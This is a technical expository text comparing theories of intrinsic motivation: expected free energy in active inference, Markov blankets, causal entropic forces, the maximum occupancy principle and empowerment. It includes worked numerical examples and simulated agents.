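Let $\pi$ be a plan, which in this literature usually means a fixed sequence of actions. The agent's model predicts which states and observations the plan will lead to, $q(s \mid \pi)$ and $q(o \mid \pi)$. The agent also has prior preferences $\tilde p(o)$, a probability distribution over the outcomes that it is built to expect. The expected free energy of the plan at one future step is

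$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, \tilde p(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\, H\big[p(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The agent adds up the scores for each step as far as its horizon and favours plans with a low total.

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about an observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under a streetlight, where they can at least tell whether the keys are there. A dark room is highly ambiguous in this sense, which is part of Friston's answer to the dark-room problem.

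Writing out the divergence in the risk term gives an equivalent form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{\big(H(O \mid \pi) - H(O \mid S, \pi)\big)}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Pragmatic value corresponds to expected reward. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, interpret reward as the log probability of an observation under the agent's preferences, so the more an agent expects an outcome, the more attractive the outcome is. Epistemic value is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects to learn. Both terms have a minus sign, so raising either value lowers the score. Friston and colleagues and Da Costa and colleagues define risk over hidden states rather than observations, which makes the second expression only a lower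 bound on the first.

This formula is attractive because it includes an incentive to explore. In reinforcement learning, designers usually encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, and they have to decide how large the bonus should be. Expected free energy expresses goals and information in the same unit, but the designer still sets their relative weight indirectly, since sharper preferences make pragmatic value count for more.

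### Preferences as set points

Prior preferences do the work of set points in a homeostatic theory. Suppose an animal's preferred temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The surprise of a temperature $x$ under these preferences is

$$-\ln \tilde p(x) = \frac{(x - 37)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is the squared distance from the set point, one of the drives that Keramati and Gutkin considered. The mean of the curve is the set point, and its width determines how urgent the need is. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 °C, a temperature of 39 °C has 8 nats more surprise than one of 37 °C. If $\sigma$ is 1 °C, the difference is 2 nats.

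Preferences are more flexible than a body's set points because they can apply to any observation, including the sight of a particular place, and can change with the situation. In *Planning and navigation as active inference*, Kaplan and Friston (2018) simulated an agent that explored a maze and then went to a target. It used context-dependent preferences to create subgoals along the route.

### Fed or hungry

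Consider an agent with two possible outcomes, fed and hungry. It expects to be fed with a probability of 0.9 and hungry with a probability of 0.1. If it rests, it will be fed with a probability of 0.2, and if it forages, with a probability of 0.8. It can always tell which outcome has occurred, so ambiguity is zero and only risk matters. For resting,

$$G = 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 1.36 \text{ nats}$$

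The same calculation for foraging gives 0.04 nats, so the agent forages. The table adds a third plan that guarantees a meal, and an agent with flat preferences, which expects the two outcomes with equal probability.

| Plan | Probability of being fed | Score if the agent prefers to be fed (0.9) | Score with flat preferences (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| Forage | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
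| Guaranteed meal | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

With flat preferences, resting and foraging have the same score, so the agent is indifferent between them. Nothing else in the formula favours food, so the preference for being fed has to come from evolution, learning or a programmer.

The agent prefers to be fed, yet it gives the guaranteed meal a *worse* score than foraging, which leaves it hungry one time in five. Risk measures how well the predicted outcomes match the preferred distribution, and an agent that expects to be hungry 10% of the time treats never being hungry as a slight mismatch. In the second form of the equation, the meal has the higher pragmatic value, but its outcome is certain in advance, so the agent learns nothing from it. Da Costa and colleagues call the resulting behaviour risk-averse because the divergence penalises plans that make disfavoured outcomes likely, though this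 is not quite caution in the everyday sense. A designer who wants the agent to take the meal has to sharpen its preferences. If the agent expects to be fed with a probability of 0.99, the meal scores 0.01, which is better than foraging's 0.43.

Ambiguity enters if the agent's sense of hunger is unreliable. Suppose a second foraging site has just as much food, but something there upsets the agent's stomach, so it misreads its own state one time in ten. Foraging at this site has a risk of 0.10 and an ambiguity of 0.33, for a total of 0.43 nats. The agent should go to the first site, where it can tell whether it has eaten enough.

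An agent can always take the plan with the lowest score, or it can choose plans with probabilities proportional to $e^{-dG}$, where $G$ is the plan's score and a larger $d$ makes the agent favour low-scoring plans more strongly. With the original preferences and $d = 1$, an agent choosing between resting and foraging would forage 79% of the time, while with $d = 10$ it would almost never rest.

### Reading the cue first

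An active inference agent should look for information while it is unsure how to reach a preferred outcome, pursue that outcome once it knows how, and then stay there. The standard test of this prediction is a simulated T-maze. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, the maze has four positions: the starting point, the left and right arms, and a spot where a cue shows which arm contains the reward. The agent does not know where the reward is and cannot leave an arm after entering it. An agent that considered only its goal would go straight into an arm and miss the reward half the time.

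If the two arms are equally likely, a reliable cue has an epistemic value of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. An agent that is already 90% sure of the right arm would gain only 0.33 nats from the cue, and an agent that is certain would gain nothing. The detour should therefore become less attractive as the agent gains experience.

The simulation in *Making the Environment an Informative Place* shows this pattern. The agent went to the cue first, then confidently to the correct arm, and collected the reward on most trials. The reward stayed on the same side, and after enough trials the agent stopped visiting the cue. *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference* describes a harder version. The side is random for three trials and fixed afterwards, and the simulated rat also has to learn that the cue is reliable.

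A reinforcement learner could also eventually learn to visit the cue by trial and error. The active inference agent can visit it the first time it enters the maze, because its model already includes the reward's two possible locations and what the cue means. This is an advantage when an agent has such a model, but in the T-maze the programmer supplies both the model and the preference for the reward.

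Friston and colleagues also describe an agent that looked at a picture of a face through a small moving window and had to decide whether the face was upright, inverted or rotated. It made eight eye movements, each to the place where it expected to learn the most. It grew more confident that the face was upright, and it avoided looking again at places it had just seen, as people tend to do.

Both of these worlds contain little that is irrelevant to the task. Epistemic value counts information about every hidden state in the agent's model, even when that information doesn't help the agent reach a preferred outcome. An agent with a richer model might spend a long time gathering information that makes no difference to it.

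The prediction that the agent will settle also depends on where information is available. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, an agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It lost one unit of energy at each step and died when it had none left. Its only preference was to avoid having zero energy. When it followed its scores strictly, it went to one food source and stayed nearby. A lower value of $d$ made it roam over more of the grid and die sooner.

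The agent stayed at the source partly for energy and partly because its observations were less ambiguous there. It could see whether a source contained food only by standing on it, and everywhere else its reading for that source was as random as a coin toss. Ambiguity was therefore 1.39 nats per step in most of the grid and 0.69 nats at either source, so even an agent that never needed to eat would have had a reason to stand at one.

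### Does exploration follow from free energy?

Friston and his colleagues originally justified expected free energy by extending the principle to plans. If an agent minimises free energy, it should expect to choose plans that will minimise free energy in the future, and because it does not know its future observations, it has to use their expected values. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this argument leads to a different formula. They carry variational free energy forward in time with as few changes as possible and call the result the free energy of the future:

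$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o, s)\big]$$

Expected free energy looks almost the same:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o, s)\big]$$

The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief after it has made the observation, while expected free energy contains its belief beforehand. The difference between the two formulas is exactly the expected information gain, so

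$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \text{information gain}$$

The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on present surprise. Expected free energy, $G$, is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. This generally puts $G$ below expected surprise, the quantity it was supposed to bound, so minimising $G$ can widen the gap between them. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore comes from how $G$ was defined, not from minimising free energy.

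They add that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because its complexity term penalises changes in belief, like the 0.57 nats in the burrow example. How much this matters depends on how the preferences enter the model. In the fed-and-hungry example, with exact beliefs, the free energy of the future reduces to expected surprise, which doesn't account for information gain. It is 1.86 nats for resting and 0.54 for foraging, and subtracting an information gain of 0.50 from each gives the earlier scores of 1.36 and 0.04. In either case, the agent has no reason to explore just to gain information.

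Friston and colleagues now agree that expected free energy "is not a bound", and they derive it in another way. Da Costa and colleagues give a general version of the argument. Let $a$ be the agent's future actions, $o$ its observations and $s$ the complete course of events in its environment. The rules of probability give

$$-\ln P(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(s \mid a) - \ln P(s, a)\big]$$

where the average is over what happens if the agent takes those actions. Da Costa and colleagues then assume that the agent is *precise*, meaning that the course of events outside it completely determines what it observes and does. With discrete states, $P(s,a)$ and $P(s,o)$ are then both equal to $P(s)$, so one can replace the other:

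$$-\ln P(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(s \mid a) - \ln P(s, o)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected free energy, with $P(s,o)$ as the preferences. Such an agent is therefore most likely to take the actions with the lowest expected free energy.

This gives the formula a foundation that does not depend on variational free energy, but it falls short of what the original argument was supposed to show. The "preferences" in the proof are the statistics of what happens to agents of this kind, so the result redescribes their behaviour without explaining it. The assumption of precision also seems to remove ambiguity, at least with discrete states, because if the environment completely determines an observation, knowing the environment leaves no uncertainty about that observation. Ambiguity can then arise only if the agent's model is coarser than the world. Da Costa and colleagues say that they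 do not consider the agent's representations, but a simulated agent plans with such a model.

Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy in practice. They limit their conclusion to discrete time and say the continuous-time version of the theory might provide a justification. As an alternative, they propose that the agent minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires. When its beliefs are accurate, this amounts to keeping risk and dropping ambiguity, so the foraging site with the unreliable hunger signal would score 0.10 instead of 0.43. The agent would still value information, and it could use the same formula for perception and planning.

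Active inference could also work with other formulas for judging plans. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separate the way an agent updates its beliefs from the quantity it uses to judge its plans. They find that other intrinsic motivations, including empowerment, can replace expected free energy with little change to the rest of the method.

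### Markov blankets

The free-energy principle attributes beliefs to a thing about its surroundings, so it needs a boundary between them. Friston and colleagues use a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for statistical networks. They divide the states of the world into internal states $\mu$, external states $\eta$ and a blanket $b$, which consists of sensory and active states. In their example of a single cell, the membrane is sensory, the filaments beneath it that move the cell are active, and the rest of the interior is internal. The blanket has to satisfy

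$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b)$$

Given the state of the blanket, the outside therefore gives no further information about the inside. Each sensory state then has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues interpret the internal state as encoding a belief in that distribution.

One dispute is about when such a blanket exists. The absence of direct influence between the inside and the outside does not guarantee one. For example, the air inside a house and the air outside affect each other only through the walls. Knowing how warm the walls are now does not make the two air temperatures independent, because both may still reflect how warm the walls were an hour ago.

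Friston and colleagues have two replies. The first specifies extra conditions on how the states circulate, under which the independence holds at each moment. The second considers whole histories. If the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly, and the random disturbances on each are separate, then their histories are independent given the starting states and the complete history of the blanket. In the house, a full record of the walls' temperature would account for everything the inside and outside temperatures share. This second reply answers the mathematical objection, but it makes blankets very common, since the house now has one too.

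Jelle Bruineberg and other philosophers argue that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that its position depends on which variables the modeller includes. On this view, finding a blanket does not show where an organism really ends, let alone that the inside has beliefs about the outside. The mathematics is also symmetrical. Friston and colleagues point out that one could swap the labels and describe the external states as tracking the internal ones, in which case the pond would be inferring the fish. They restrict the straightforward use of the principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. This excludes very simple objects but does not explain why the rest should count as having beliefs.

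These disputes affect the claim that everything that persists minimises free energy, but not the simulated rat in the T-maze, because the programmer decides which variables are its observations and actions, as in the simulations of empowerment.

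## The maximum occupancy principle

Homeostasis, empowerment and active inference each give an agent somewhere to settle, whether at a set point, in the middle of a room or beside a food source. Real animals seem more restless. Newborn babies move their limbs without any apparent purpose, and infants babble with their voices and their hands. Animals vary how they act even when they have a well-defined task. The neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote and his colleagues in Barcelona treat this variability as the aim of behaviour. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to pass through as many different paths of actions and states as it can, and it eats or hides only so that it can keep moving. In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared*, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz call the resulting behaviour "guided variability".

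### Causal entropic forces

An earlier proposal of this kind came from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced present arrangements with future paths. Their force pushes a system towards states from which its future over the next $\tau$ seconds is most varied:

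$$F(x_0) = T_c\, \nabla S_c(x_0, \tau), \qquad S_c(x_0,\tau) = -k_B \sum_{\text{paths}} p(\text{path} \mid x_0) \ln p(\text{path} \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, $T_c$ sets the strength of the force and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the entropy to physical units. (The sum over paths is strictly an integral.)

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. In a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a large disc knocked a small disc into a narrow tube, freeing a third disc that the large one could not reach. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string together and brought an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough.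 For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through a semicircle. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that they might have found a universal model of adaptive behaviour, with applications from economics to cosmology.

Nothing in known physics makes a disc obey this force, and the science writer Ball (2013) pointed out that the researchers had simply imposed it. Wissner-Gross and Freer anticipated this objection, suggesting that natural selection might favour agents that estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. On that reading, the proposal is a theory of planning rather than a new force. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, claimed to have published the main relations a decade earlier.

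A more serious objection is that the formula may give no force at all. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, notes that the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. In the simulations, the random kicks were equally strong everywhere, so each step added the same uncertainty wherever the system was. The sum is then the same for all starting points, and its gradient is zero. Absorbing walls would change this, but the simulated walls were elastic, and a bounce only mirrors the path. Kappen allows that the argument might not apply to the tool and string puzzles if part of the system's state was hidden. He sees no such exception for the particle and the pole, so the formula does not explain why they moved as they did.

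### Entropy as a measure of occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle avoids Kappen's objection because the agent chooses its actions, and some states leave it more choices than others. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, begin by asking how to measure the occupancy of a path. Let $C(p)$ be the amount gained by a step of probability $p$. They require that improbable steps gain more than probable ones, that the gain change smoothly with $p$, and that the average gain from a two-step path equal the sum of the average gains from its steps. Only one family of functions satisfies these conditions:

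$$C(p) = -k \ln p, \qquad k > 0$$

This is because probabilities multiply along a path, and the logarithm turns products into sums. If an agent takes two steps, each with a probability of 1/5, the path has a probability of 1/25, and $\ln 25$ is twice $\ln 5$. A gain of $1 - p$ would not add up this way, as it gives 0.8 for each step but only 0.96 for the path.

The gain is the surprise of the step, and the average gain is the entropy. An agent cannot increase its gain by always choosing a rare action, because the action would then no longer be rare. With five actions, choosing each with equal probability gives an average gain of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats per step. If the agent takes one action 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the average falls to 0.22 nats.

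The proof establishes how to measure occupancy if it has to add up over time. It does not show that animals maximise it.

Each step involves both a choice by the agent and a response from the world, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give them separate weights, $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$. The return from a path is

$$R = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ln\big[\pi(a_t \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)^{\beta}\big]$$

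and the value of a state is the average return from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's actions, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state $S'$ is once the agent has acted. In a deterministic world the second entropy is zero, so $\beta$ has no effect.

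Because the terms add up, the agent can split the value of a state into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. This recursion is called a Bellman equation, and it means the agent doesn't have to compare whole paths. Mutual information doesn't generally add up over steps in this way. Suppose a coin toss puts an agent in one of two states. In one state the agent then chooses between two actions at random, and in the other it always takes a third action. The action reveals how the coin landed, so the whole sequence of actions carries 1 bit of information about the sequence of states. Measuring the information at each step and adding up the results leaves out this bit.

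### From the Bellman equation to a policy

For a given state, let $Q(a)$ be everything that action $a$ contributes apart from the entropy of the choice itself:

$$Q(a) = \beta H(S' \mid s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The agent has to choose probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a)]$ and add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another changes nothing, so $Q(a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a)$ must be equal for all actions. It follows that

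$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\alpha}}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

The policy is a softmax, which gives better actions a higher probability but never excludes an available action. The value of a state is a log-sum-exp, which increases with both the quality and the number of available actions. If $n$ actions each have value $Q$, the state's value is $Q + \alpha \ln n$.

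The formula for $V^*$ depends on the values of later states, which are also unknown at first. A program can set all the values to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the same solution, and that it is the best possible.

Take the case $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, in which only the variety of actions counts. An agent that will always have five equally good actions, with a discount factor of 0.9, has a value of

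$$V = \ln 5 + 0.9V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\ln 5}{0.1} = 16.1 \text{ nats}$$

A dead agent has only one "action", staying dead. Its entropy is zero at every step, so its value is zero.

Now suppose the agent stands beside a fatal drop and has two actions, one that kills it and one that leads to the safe life with five actions. The safe action has $Q = 0.9 \times 16.1 = 14.5$ and the fatal one has $Q = 0$. The odds in favour of safety are about $e^{14.5}$ to 1 (exactly $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ to 1), so the agent steps off the edge about once in two million choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, the odds would be only 5 to 1. The agent's caution comes entirely from how much it values future choices, and changing $\alpha$ would not increase it, because $\alpha$ scales all the values equally.

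The same calculation shows how hunger directs behaviour. Suppose the agent will starve after four steps unless it reaches food, which is four steps away. One of its five actions leads towards the food. If it takes any of the others, it can wander freely for three more steps before it dies, and that path is worth 4.4 nats. The route to the food offers almost no choice for three steps but leads to the safe life, so it is worth 11.7 nats. The agent takes the step towards the food 99.5% of the time. With plenty of energy, it could take any of the five actions and still reach food later, so it would choose among them almost evenly.

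With $\beta = 0$, the agent values having actions to choose from even if they do nothing. A box with two disconnected buttons is worth $\ln 2$ nats per press, although the agent's empowerment there is zero. Survival depends on the programmer giving a dead agent only one action. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead measure randomness relative to a default policy. If that policy gives every available action an equal chance, the score for a state with $n$ actions is $H(A \mid s) - \ln n$, which is at most zero in any state and exactly zero in death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent with this score, and it soon died.

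### Wandering, fleeing and dancing

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agents with agents that earned one point for every step they stayed alive. Such a survival agent normally repeats whatever is safest. To vary its behaviour, the researchers usually made it act at random on a fixed share of its steps. They set that share so that both kinds of agent lived equally long on average. All the agents had exact models of their worlds except in the experiment with a four-legged body, and $\beta$ was zero unless stated otherwise.

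The simplest world was a grid of four connected rooms, each with 25 cells and a food source in one corner. An agent had up to nine actions, including staying still. It lost one unit of energy per step, gained 10 at a food source and could store up to 100. In runs of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent spread its time over all four rooms and visited every cell, except when food provided much less energy. The survival agent, which also received a tiny reward for food, spent most of its time near one food source, although it acted at random on 45% of its steps. An agent that only moved at random starved before it had seen much of the grid.

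With only five units of energy left, the occupancy agent went to the food with little or no variation. When the researchers reduced the amount of energy it could store, it ate more often, although nothing rewarded eating. In another version, any action the agent took in one of the rooms moved it to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in that room because they valued unpredictable outcomes. Agents with a discount factor closer to 1 tended to avoid it because they could not reliably get food there.

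In a second grid, which had an obstacle in the middle, a simulated mouse had to leave its safe home to eat, while a cat tended to move towards the mouse. The mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked being caught when it was close to starving. The mouse that maximised occupancy circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the survival agent's circuits were clockwise. Circling in either direction draws the cat away from the food, so the survival agent had no reason to use both.

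In the next experiment, with a cart and pole, the agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The survival agent kept the pole close to upright, the safest position. The occupancy agent continually swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. The survival agent's behaviour still showed little variety when they added random actions to match the two agents' lifespans. They then made pushes fail at random on one half of the track. Agents with $\beta = 0$ avoided that half, while those with a positive $\beta$ spent more time there, even though this could shorten their lives considerably.

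In another experiment, an agent shared a five-by-five arena with a pet that moved at random, and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent valued only the extra action of operating it. With $\beta = 1$, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet made the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The word seems too strong, since the agent would do the same for any object that moved at random.

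The four-legged occupancy agent learned with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that rewards variety of action alongside the usual task reward, which was set to zero here. The only condition was that the agent died if its torso dropped too low or rose too high. It learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. The survival agent made much shorter excursions and spent long periods almost stationary. When the body also needed energy, the occupancy agent went straight to a food source and afterwards made varied trips away from it. It reached the food sooner than the survival agents, even though the comparison excluded one of the five survival agents because it often failed to find the food.

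The occupancy agent varies its behaviour where mistakes do little harm and becomes almost predictable where they are fatal, whereas an agent that acts at random on a fixed share of its steps is as erratic beside a predator as in an empty room. The occupancy agent therefore gets more variety out of a life of the same length. This timing is more informative than the overall increase in variability, which is expected of an agent rewarded for variety.

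### What an animal should do

The principle predicts that an animal will range widely and vary its movements when it is safe and well fed, and will act directly when its energy is low. Homeostasis also predicts directed action in a hungry animal, but it allows a sated one to rest. Maximum occupancy might also lead to rest if moving used more energy than staying still, because an agent that valued its future paths might lie still to save energy for later. In the grid with four rooms, both used the same amount of energy, so the agent had nothing to gain by resting. The fact that many real animals rest for much of the day may therefore not be evidence against the principle.

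The principle also predicts that behaviour will stay varied after learning ends, unlike exploration driven by curiosity. The agents in the grids knew their worlds completely from the first step and still kept wandering.

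## Whether one principle can be derived from another

Empowerment, expected free energy and the maximum occupancy score all consist of entropies and divergences. Homeostasis seems to fit too, since a bell-shaped preference in active inference acts as a set point. Several researchers have therefore proposed a common formula for some or all of these principles. A common formula might mean the principles are one idea in several notations, or only that they share a mathematical language.

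The mutual information between an action and the next state helps to separate these possibilities:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Empowerment, the maximum of this quantity, rises with the variety of results the agent can bring about and falls with the unpredictability of each action's result. Now consider an active inference agent that observes the whole state, so that ambiguity is zero, and has flat preferences over $N$ possible states. Its expected free energy for an action $a$ is

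$$G(a) = \ln N - H(S' \mid A = a)$$

This agent seeks a low score, so it favours actions whose results are hard to predict. Both formulas contain the entropy of the next state given the action, but this term has opposite effects on behaviour.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms and press one button there. Each room has two buttons and two lamps. In room X, either button lights one of the lamps at random. In room Y, each button always lights its own lamp. The agent knows this, can see which lamp comes on, looks only one step ahead and has no preference between the lamps.

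| Principle | Room X | Room Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | Y |
| Active inference (a low score is better) | 0 nats | 0.69 nats | X |
| Maximum occupancy, counting only actions ($\beta = 0$) | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | Either |
| Maximum occupancy, counting states equally ($\beta = 1$) | 1.39 nats | 0.69 nats | X |
| Homeostasis, if neither lamp affects a vital quantity | 0 | 0 | Either |

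The active inference agent prefers room X because the lamps there come on in exactly the proportions it expects. In room Y, it knows which lamp each button will light, and an outcome known with certainty diverges from a uniform preference by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

That is the same amount as 1 bit, and the match is not a coincidence. With full observation, the average risk over the agent's actions is

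$$\mathbb{E}_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s' \mid a) \,\|\, \tilde p(s')\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s') \,\|\, \tilde p(s')\big) + I(A;S')$$

The first term on the right measures how far the overall mix of outcomes is from the agent's preferences. If the agent presses both buttons equally often, each lamp comes on half the time in either room, and this term is zero. The risk that an active inference agent tries to reduce then equals the mutual information that an empowerment maximiser tries to increase.

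A defender of active inference could object that organisms do not have flat preferences. If the agent's preferences give one lamp a probability of 0.9, the best plan in room Y scores 0.11 nats and any plan in room X scores 0.51, so the agent chooses room Y. It switches to room Y when its preference for one lamp passes 80%. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Alex Kiefer suggests that preferences should ideally come from the agent's own model of the world, with its actions averaged out. If the agent had always pressed both buttons equally often, that would make its preferences flat again.

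The 80% threshold also shows that active inference does not fully reproduce homeostasis. Suppose one of the lamps warms a cold agent. A homeostatic agent will choose room Y however small the benefit, because it can light the warm lamp there every time. An active inference agent with a mild preference for warmth will still choose room X.

The agent prefers room X only because expected free energy includes an information gain term, which, according to Millidge and colleagues, does not follow from minimising free energy. Without this term, an agent with flat preferences would score both rooms at 0.69 nats.

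### Interchangeable motives

Biehl and colleagues looked for common ground in the procedure by which an agent reaches a decision. They split active inference into three steps. The agent updates its beliefs about the consequences of each action sequence, scores the sequences, and then chooses among them. In their framework, an intrinsic motivation is a function that takes these beliefs and an action sequence $a$ and returns a score $M$. The agent then favours sequences with high scores:

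$$q(a \mid \phi) \propto e^{\,d\,M(a,\,\phi)}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the agent's beliefs, and $d$ determines how strongly it favours high scores. Active inference combines belief and choice by minimising one quantity,

$$F(\phi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(a) \,\|\, q(a \mid \phi)\big)$$

where $F$ is the ordinary variational free energy of the agent's beliefs and $r(a)$ is the distribution from which it draws its actions. The divergence pulls $r$ towards the sequences that score well. Biehl and colleagues point out that the sum is not strictly a variational free energy, because $\phi$ appears both in the belief and in the model against which the agent compares it. They could not find a generative model from which standard variational inference would lead directly to active inference.

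In this procedure, $M$ can be the empowerment that the agent will have after the sequence, the information it will gain about how its environment works, or the negative of expected free energy. It can also be predictive information, the mutual information between one stretch of sensor readings and the next, which is high when the readings are varied but earlier ones help to predict later ones.

Predictive information requires at least two readings, so the agent would have to press twice. For any fixed sequence of presses, predictive information is zero in both rooms. The lamps in room X are random, so seeing one does not help predict the next. In room Y the agent knows both lamps in advance, so the first reading adds no information. An agent with this motive would therefore have no reason to prefer either room.

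With the same beliefs and the same rule for choosing, the agent goes to room Y if its motive is empowerment and to room X if its motive is expected free energy. The framework is useful for comparing motives on equal terms, as Biehl and colleagues propose. But because it works equally well with either motive, it gives no reason to think that one follows from the other.

Universal agents are idealised learners that consider every environment in a very large class and weigh each by its probability. Biehl and colleagues show that a special case of their model is equivalent to a finite version of the model these agents use. The equivalence concerns only beliefs, so it does not imply that a universal agent would seek empowerment.

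### Distance from a target

A more ambitious proposal derives the motives themselves from a single formula. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, describe an agent as bringing the actual distribution of events closer to a target distribution $\tau$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,z) \,\|\, \tau(x,z)\big)$$

The inputs $x$ are everything the agent senses. The other variables, $z$, can be its actions, its skills, the hidden states of the world or the parameters of its model. Different choices of $z$ and $\tau$ lead to different motives. For example, if $z$ represents the hidden states, the formula rewards both learning from past inputs and seeking informative future ones.

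Suppose $z$ is the agent's action, and the target specifies how often the agent should take each action but does not use inputs to predict actions. Without a task reward, the formula then encourages varied actions, much as maximum occupancy does with $\beta = 0$. However, if the target gives each of the $n$ available actions probability $1/n$, the divergence is $\ln n - H(A)$. This is the default-policy score that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, with its sign reversed, so death again scores as well as the most varied life. Hafner and colleagues also allow targets with weights that do not add up to one. If each action has a weight of 1 in every state, the divergence becomes $-H(A)$ and death no longer scores as well as the most varied life, but the designer has to choose those weights.

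To obtain empowerment, they use a target with flat preferences over inputs and a predictor that guesses the action from the inputs, like Mohamed and Rezende's decoder. The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid a) \,\|\, \tau(x)\big)}_{\text{control}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tau(a \mid x) - \ln p(a)\big]}_{\text{empowerment}}$$

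The empowerment part measures the influence of the agent's actual behaviour, called its effective empowerment. If the predictor is perfect and the agent presses both buttons equally often, the empowerment and control parts are both zero in room X. In room Y each is 0.69 nats, so they cancel and the total is also zero. An agent that minimised the whole formula would therefore have no preference between the rooms. It would choose room Y if it considered only empowerment and room X if it considered only control. The control part here is the same quantity as the risk in active inference.

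*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) helps explain the tie by showing that the joint divergence equals the divergence between actual and preferred observations plus a term for errors in the target's predictor. With a perfect predictor, only the first term remains, and both lamps come on equally often in either room.

Empowerment is therefore one term in the formula, and minimising the formula does not always increase it. In Hafner and colleagues' account of active inference, expected free energy differs from the joint divergence by the entropy of the agent's inputs, so it leads an agent to seek the most probable inputs instead of matching a whole distribution. The version with a risk term, used for the two rooms, does match a distribution. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*,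 also rebuilds active inference from divergences, without using expected free energy. His criterion equals variational free energy for perception, but for action it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term. Active inference thus has more than one formula, and a proof about one may not hold for another.

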